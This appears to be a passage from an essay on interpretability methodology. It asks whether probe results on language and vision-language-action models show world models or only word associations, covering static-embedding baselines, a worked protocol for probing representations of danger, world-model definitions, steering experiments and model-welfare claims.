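One test compared two groups of probes at delays of 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps on four sets of tasks. The baseline probes received only e(t), while the others also received OpenVLA's hidden states. The hypothesis was that the probes with hidden states would have a higher R-squared.

The hidden states did better than the embeddings in all 16 combinations, and most of the confidence intervals didn't overlap. For the best probes, R-squared was 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead. In an early version of the model, the embeddings sometimes did better.

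In 12 of the 16 combinations, the best probe seems to have used the hidden states and the embeddings together. It therefore measured what the hidden states add to the embeddings, much like conditional probing, rather than whether the hidden states alone do better than the embeddings. Molinari and colleagues also took the best of many probes from four layers, while the baseline had only one layer, which favours the hidden states.

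The result is good evidence that OpenVLA's layers add predictive information to the average embedding, but weaker evidence of a world model. Averaging the patches discards information about where things are in the image, and the layers may only have preserved it. A hidden state that encoded just the arm's next movement would also help to predict the next image. A higher score also doesn't show that OpenVLA uses the information, although the paper describes the comparison as isolating a causal effect.

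### A worked protocol for detecting danger

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on stories and concludes that a model represents whether a situation is dangerous. Stories about dangerous situations mention things like knives and ambulances, so the probe may have learned to detect little more than those words. Banning the word "danger" from the stories would help about as little as banning emotion words did.

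**Stimuli.** The main texts come in sets of four.

| Text | Dangerous? |
|---|---|
| The rope holding the climber is frayed. The rope holding the crate is new. | Yes |
| The rope holding the climber is new. The rope holding the crate is frayed. | No |
| The rope holding the crate is frayed. The rope holding the climber is new. | No |
| The rope holding the crate is new. The rope holding the climber is frayed. | Yes |

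The four texts in each set contain the same words, and each word appears in each position equally often in texts labeled "yes" and texts labeled "no". The researcher ends every text with the same neutral sentence and reads the hidden state at its last token. There are 20 sets for each of 20 kinds of hazard, such as ropes, brakes, medicines and thin ice, which makes 1,600 texts. People who don't know the purpose of the study check the labels.

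In a second group of texts, one number varies. The situation in "The climber ran out of water x hours ago" becomes more dangerous as x grows, while the situation in "The climber has water for another x hours" becomes less dangerous. A fixed score for each number would move the scores of both texts in the same direction. A third group contains paraphrases and Chinese translations that share no content words or tokens with the main texts.

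The researcher trains the probe on 16 kinds of hazard and tests it on the other four, then rotates until every kind has been in the test set once. No content word appears in both the training and test sets. The researcher chooses the layer and the probe's settings using only the training hazards, and computes confidence intervals by resampling the 20 kinds of hazard rather than individual texts.

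Within each set of four, the average input embedding must have an AUC of 0.5, and so must a linear probe on the embeddings concatenated in order. Any other score means the texts contain a mistake. A harder baseline multiplies the embeddings of "climber" and "frayed" when they occur in the same sentence. It can learn that a person paired with something damaged means danger, and it may generalise from "frayed" to "cracked". The last baseline uses 99 networks with trained embeddings and randomised layers, which allows a p-value as low as 0.01.

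In one control, the ropes are red and blue instead of frayed and new, and the probe's danger score shouldn't depend on which one holds the climber. In another, both ropes hold crates, and the score should be low even if one is frayed. The researcher also asks the model directly whether each situation is dangerous. If it can't answer correctly, the texts are too hard for it, and a failed probe is little evidence about how the probe would do on easier texts.

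In an intervention test, the model reads a dangerous text while the researcher replaces the part of its hidden state along the probe's direction with the value from the matching safe text. The model then chooses between stopping and carrying on, labelled A and B. The researcher switches the labels in half of the trials so that a preference for one letter can't produce the effect, and compares the effect with that of same-sized changes along random directions and along a direction made from single words such as "danger" and "knife".

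The researcher fixes the criteria before looking at the results. The claim passes only if the AUC within the sets of four is at least 0.75 on new hazards and the whole 95% interval for its lead over the best baseline is above zero. The scores must also move in opposite directions in the two water examples and hold up in the paraphrases and translations, and the tested direction must change the model's choices more than either comparison direction does.

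The original probe's direction probably tracks vocabulary if the probe has an AUC near 1 on ordinary stories but about 0.5 on the sets of four, while the model answers direct questions about those sets correctly. The model may still represent danger in some other way, which a new probe trained on the sets of four could find. If the new probe does no better than the multiplied embeddings, the hidden states may only record which person goes with which damaged object. If it beats every baseline but the intervention changes nothing, the information can be read from the hidden states, but there is no evidence that the model uses it in that form.

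## What does it show when the baseline explains most of a result?

When word vectors reproduce most of a probe's score, most of that score is not evidence that the model computed something from context. How much this weakens the original conclusion depends on what the conclusion was. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the problem "estimand/claim mismatch". An estimand is the quantity a measurement estimates, and the mismatch occurs when "the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about". The paper's example is a researcher who shows that a linear probe can read a concept and then reports that the network computes it.

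Testing more place names gives a more precise estimate of how well a linear probe predicts latitude from Llama's hidden states, but it doesn't show whether Llama's layers compute where places are.

| Claim | What would test it | If word vectors score as well |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read latitude from the hidden states | The probe's score | Still true |
| The model has learned which places go together | The model's own embeddings and hidden states | May still be true |
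| The layers work out location from context | The increment over the baseline | Loses most of its support |
| The model uses the information | Interventions | Still open |

### The embedding table is part of the model

One reply is that the model learned its embeddings too. Khatir and colleagues stress that input embeddings, unlike GloVe, are parameters of the language model and feed directly into its layers. If these embeddings group cities by country, the model has learned something about cities. Yetman's four conditions for representation don't require a state to depend on context, so a fixed vector can meet them if the model uses it in the right way.

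*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that a few waves of different lengths make up most of the structure in GPT-2-XL's number embeddings. A wave that repeats every ten numbers, for instance, has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it tracks the last digit. Models trained from scratch were worse at addition, and giving them only the pre-trained embeddings fixed this. A probe for a property like the last digit might do as well at layer 0 as at any later layer, but the model would still depend on that property to add.

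This reply defends claims about the information a model has about words, but not claims about what its layers do with them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) build that distinction into a definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. They say a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover a simplified state of the world from its hidden states. The world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover the same state from the input. Their first example is word co-occurrence, and they say more work would be needed before calling Gurnee and Tegmark's map learned.

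Taken strictly, the definition excludes everything that a linear probe can get from averaged embeddings. Let x list the share of a text that each vocabulary item makes up, and let E be the embedding matrix, with one row per item. The average embedding is Eᵀx, and a linear probe with weights w computes

w · (Eᵀx) = (Ew) · x

The right-hand side applies a fixed score for each vocabulary item directly to the token shares. This is a linear function of the input, so the property was already present in the input, even though nobody could have written down the scores without learning them from text. The definition requires only that a simple function exist, regardless of where it came from, so it is a sensible test of the layers but a poor guide to what training taught the model.

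The reply is also weaker when the baseline is GloVe, because GloVe isn't part of Llama. A match with GloVe shows that ordinary text contains the information. Only the model's own embeddings can show whether its table stores it. (In Llama-2-7B, they predict places about as well as GloVe does.)

### Associations as a kind of meaning

The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps", a line Barenholtz quotes. If a word's associations are part of its meaning, a baseline that matches the model may show only that a simple method can capture some meaning.

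Piantadosi and Hill (2022) make a strong case for this view in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They respond to Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't know the meaning of "coconut" because it couldn't pick one out. Piantadosi and Hill reply that this assumes meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and things in the world. "Justice" has no object to point at. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be a pheromone used by intelligent ants, and it would still be a stamp if someone paid for it and attached it to a letter to have it delivered.

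On this "conceptual role" view, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, and reference is one optional part of that role. People who didn't know that water is H₂O still meant something by "water". To find out what a word means in a model, researchers would have to examine how the model's internal states relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill's evidence includes the geometry of static word vectors.

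But averaged vectors cannot capture all of conceptual role. The similarity between the vectors for "stamp" and "letter" shows that the two are related, but not that the stamp goes on the letter. Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with "true" and "false" in the right way.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-2-style model on logical formulas, then used a probe on the model to predict whether two new formulas had the same truth value. The probe was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 49.9% on an untrained network. Word counts can't determine these values in general. For example, "(not true) or false" is false and "(not false) or true" is true, though both contain the same words. When the researchers changed the language so that a formula's value could depend on what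 surrounded it, accuracy fell to 79.9%.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that models may also get meaning from their training text by inheriting reference from the people who wrote it, much as a person can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

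Both sides appeal to Takens's theorem, which implies that a long enough series of single measurements can usually reveal the shape of the larger system that produced them. Piantadosi and Hill use results like it to argue that text, though it records only a little of human thought, could let a model recover some of the thought behind it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn that if joining successive measurements already reconstructs the system, finding the reconstruction inside a network doesn't show that the network learned much. These conclusions are compatible, because text could make some of the thought behind it recoverable even if a network deserves little credit for recovering it.

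### What a world model would add

Someone can accept all this and still deny that associations make a world model. *Beyond World Models* (2025) defines a world model as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. A map of fixed places wouldn't meet that definition, even if no baseline came close to matching the result. Gurnee and Tegmark claimed only that language models have the "basic ingredients" of a world model.

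Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require less: a model only has to represent the current state, not the rules by which it changes. The baseline therefore matters most for their definition. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) likewise requires a non-trivial recovery of the hidden variables that generated the data, and points out that different sets of variables can fit the same data equally well. For example, a probe can score well on latitude by using either latitude itself or country membership.

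The best argument for associations is that some of them reflect the world. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, word vectors contain maps because the distance between two places affects how often people mention them together. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August" because of the seasons. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of the chords in Bach's chorales. Gurnee and Tegmark's choice between "superficial statistics" and representations that reflect the real world is therefore less stark than it sounds.

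Fixed associations can't adjust to context, so a single vector for "May" has to cover the month and every other use of the word. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the representations of the months formed a more regular circle as they passed through a language model's layers.

Barenholtz suggests testing items whose described location or date differs from what their names suggest. For example, the people of Marseille might rebuild their city on the coast of Norway in a story. The name is still associated with the Mediterranean, but a model that tracks the story should place the city in the north. Since the word "Norway" could itself shift the answer north, the test needs a control story that uses the same words but in which Marseille doesn't move.

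### Matching a score without matching the mechanism

An equal R-squared is weak evidence that two methods use the same mechanism. GloVe may place a town in the east partly because the vector for its name is closer to those for British spellings. Llama may instead use stored information about which country the town is in. The two would still get similar scores if they sorted the same towns into the same regions.

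Barenholtz's regressions narrow this down only a little. Adding static vectors to Llama's hidden states raised R-squared by at most 0.01, so the hidden states already contain nearly all the linearly readable information about place and date that the static vectors have. We can't tell from this whether Llama got that information from the same associations. Comparing the errors item by item would help, because methods that rely on the same associations should tend to misplace the same towns.

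It also doesn't show whether Llama uses the shared part. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed spatial representations in two older models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and this affected both next-word prediction and a task that depends on geography. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), probes for spatial variables reached an R-squared of at most 0.40, yet replacing states in the middle layers reliably shifted the model's answers. A modest probe score therefore doesn't rule out a causal role.

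Steering and deletion experiments can also be ambiguous. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) steered a model along spatial directions and asked it where an object was. The answer matched the steering in all 100 cases for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 5 of 100 for "behind". A vector that only makes the model more likely to say "above" would also pass this test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. Deleting the part of a representation that word vectors predict might therefore change nothing, even if the model normally uses that part, because another pathway can replace it.

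Knowing where information comes from doesn't tell us whether the model uses it. The number embeddings are present before the first layer and matter a great deal for addition, but Lepori and colleagues' models built a grid from context and mostly failed to use it for a new task.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses informational theories of representation, on which representing something means carrying information about it, whether or not that information is used. On such a theory, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. But averaged GloVe vectors also carry information about latitude, so anyone who relies on this theory has to accept that the vectors represent latitude or add a condition such as Yetman's requirement of a causal role.

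### Unfair comparisons

Static vectors are a weak model of word associations. Barenholtz gives the example of "sharp", which has the same vector in "sharp pain" and "sharp suit". Averaging the vectors also discards word order. Barenholtz therefore treats the scores as a lower bound on how much word associations can explain. If this method explains most of a result, a better model of associations might explain more.

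The comparison can also favour the baseline, as when entity vectors come with the right person or place already identified. A lead for the model is then impressive, but a tie could be due to the baseline's extra information. When the baseline is at a disadvantage, the result is most informative if it does well despite its limited information. If it does badly, the model's lead may come from better associations.

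Barenholtz's appeal to richer associations is testable only if "association" has a definite meaning. All of Llama's information about places came from patterns in text, so if the word covers any such pattern, however complicated, no experiment could count against the associative explanation. A narrower definition might allow only fixed vectors for words or entities, which a method can add together but not combine in any other way. Under that definition, the within-country ordering that remains in Llama's hidden states is evidence against the explanation, at least with the vectors tested so far.

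Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding, even for new places and people, can't by itself distinguish a representation of the world from associations in text. The paper doesn't claim that language models lack world models. Barenholtz accepts that their advantage over static vectors could reflect better associations or "something of a different kind", and that these comparisons can't fully separate the two. The paper recommends that future studies report how far a model outperforms static vectors and whether it only sorts items more finely or has some different structure.

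### Model welfare

Findings such as a pain direction come up in discussions of model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally. Barenholtz cautions against treating decodability as evidence of internal states. For example, averaged GloVe vectors, which hardly anyone thinks can feel pain, separate sentences about pain from other sentences fairly well.

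Even if a model represented pain in a way that no baseline could match, this would be only weak evidence about the model's welfare. The model might still only represent the pain of the people it reads about, as a doctor does when reading a patient's notes. To bear on welfare, the evidence would have to connect the representation to the model's own condition and give some reason to think that condition feels like something or is bad for the model. Sofroniew and colleagues make no such claim about Claude. They call what they found "functional emotions" and don't imply subjective experience.

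A strong baseline also doesn't show that a model feels nothing. Someone could probably guess from the words in a person's diary which days were painful, and that would be no reason to doubt the pain. Barenholtz says the results don't show that models lack internal states, and hopes the baseline will make these discussions "better calibrated rather than dismissive".
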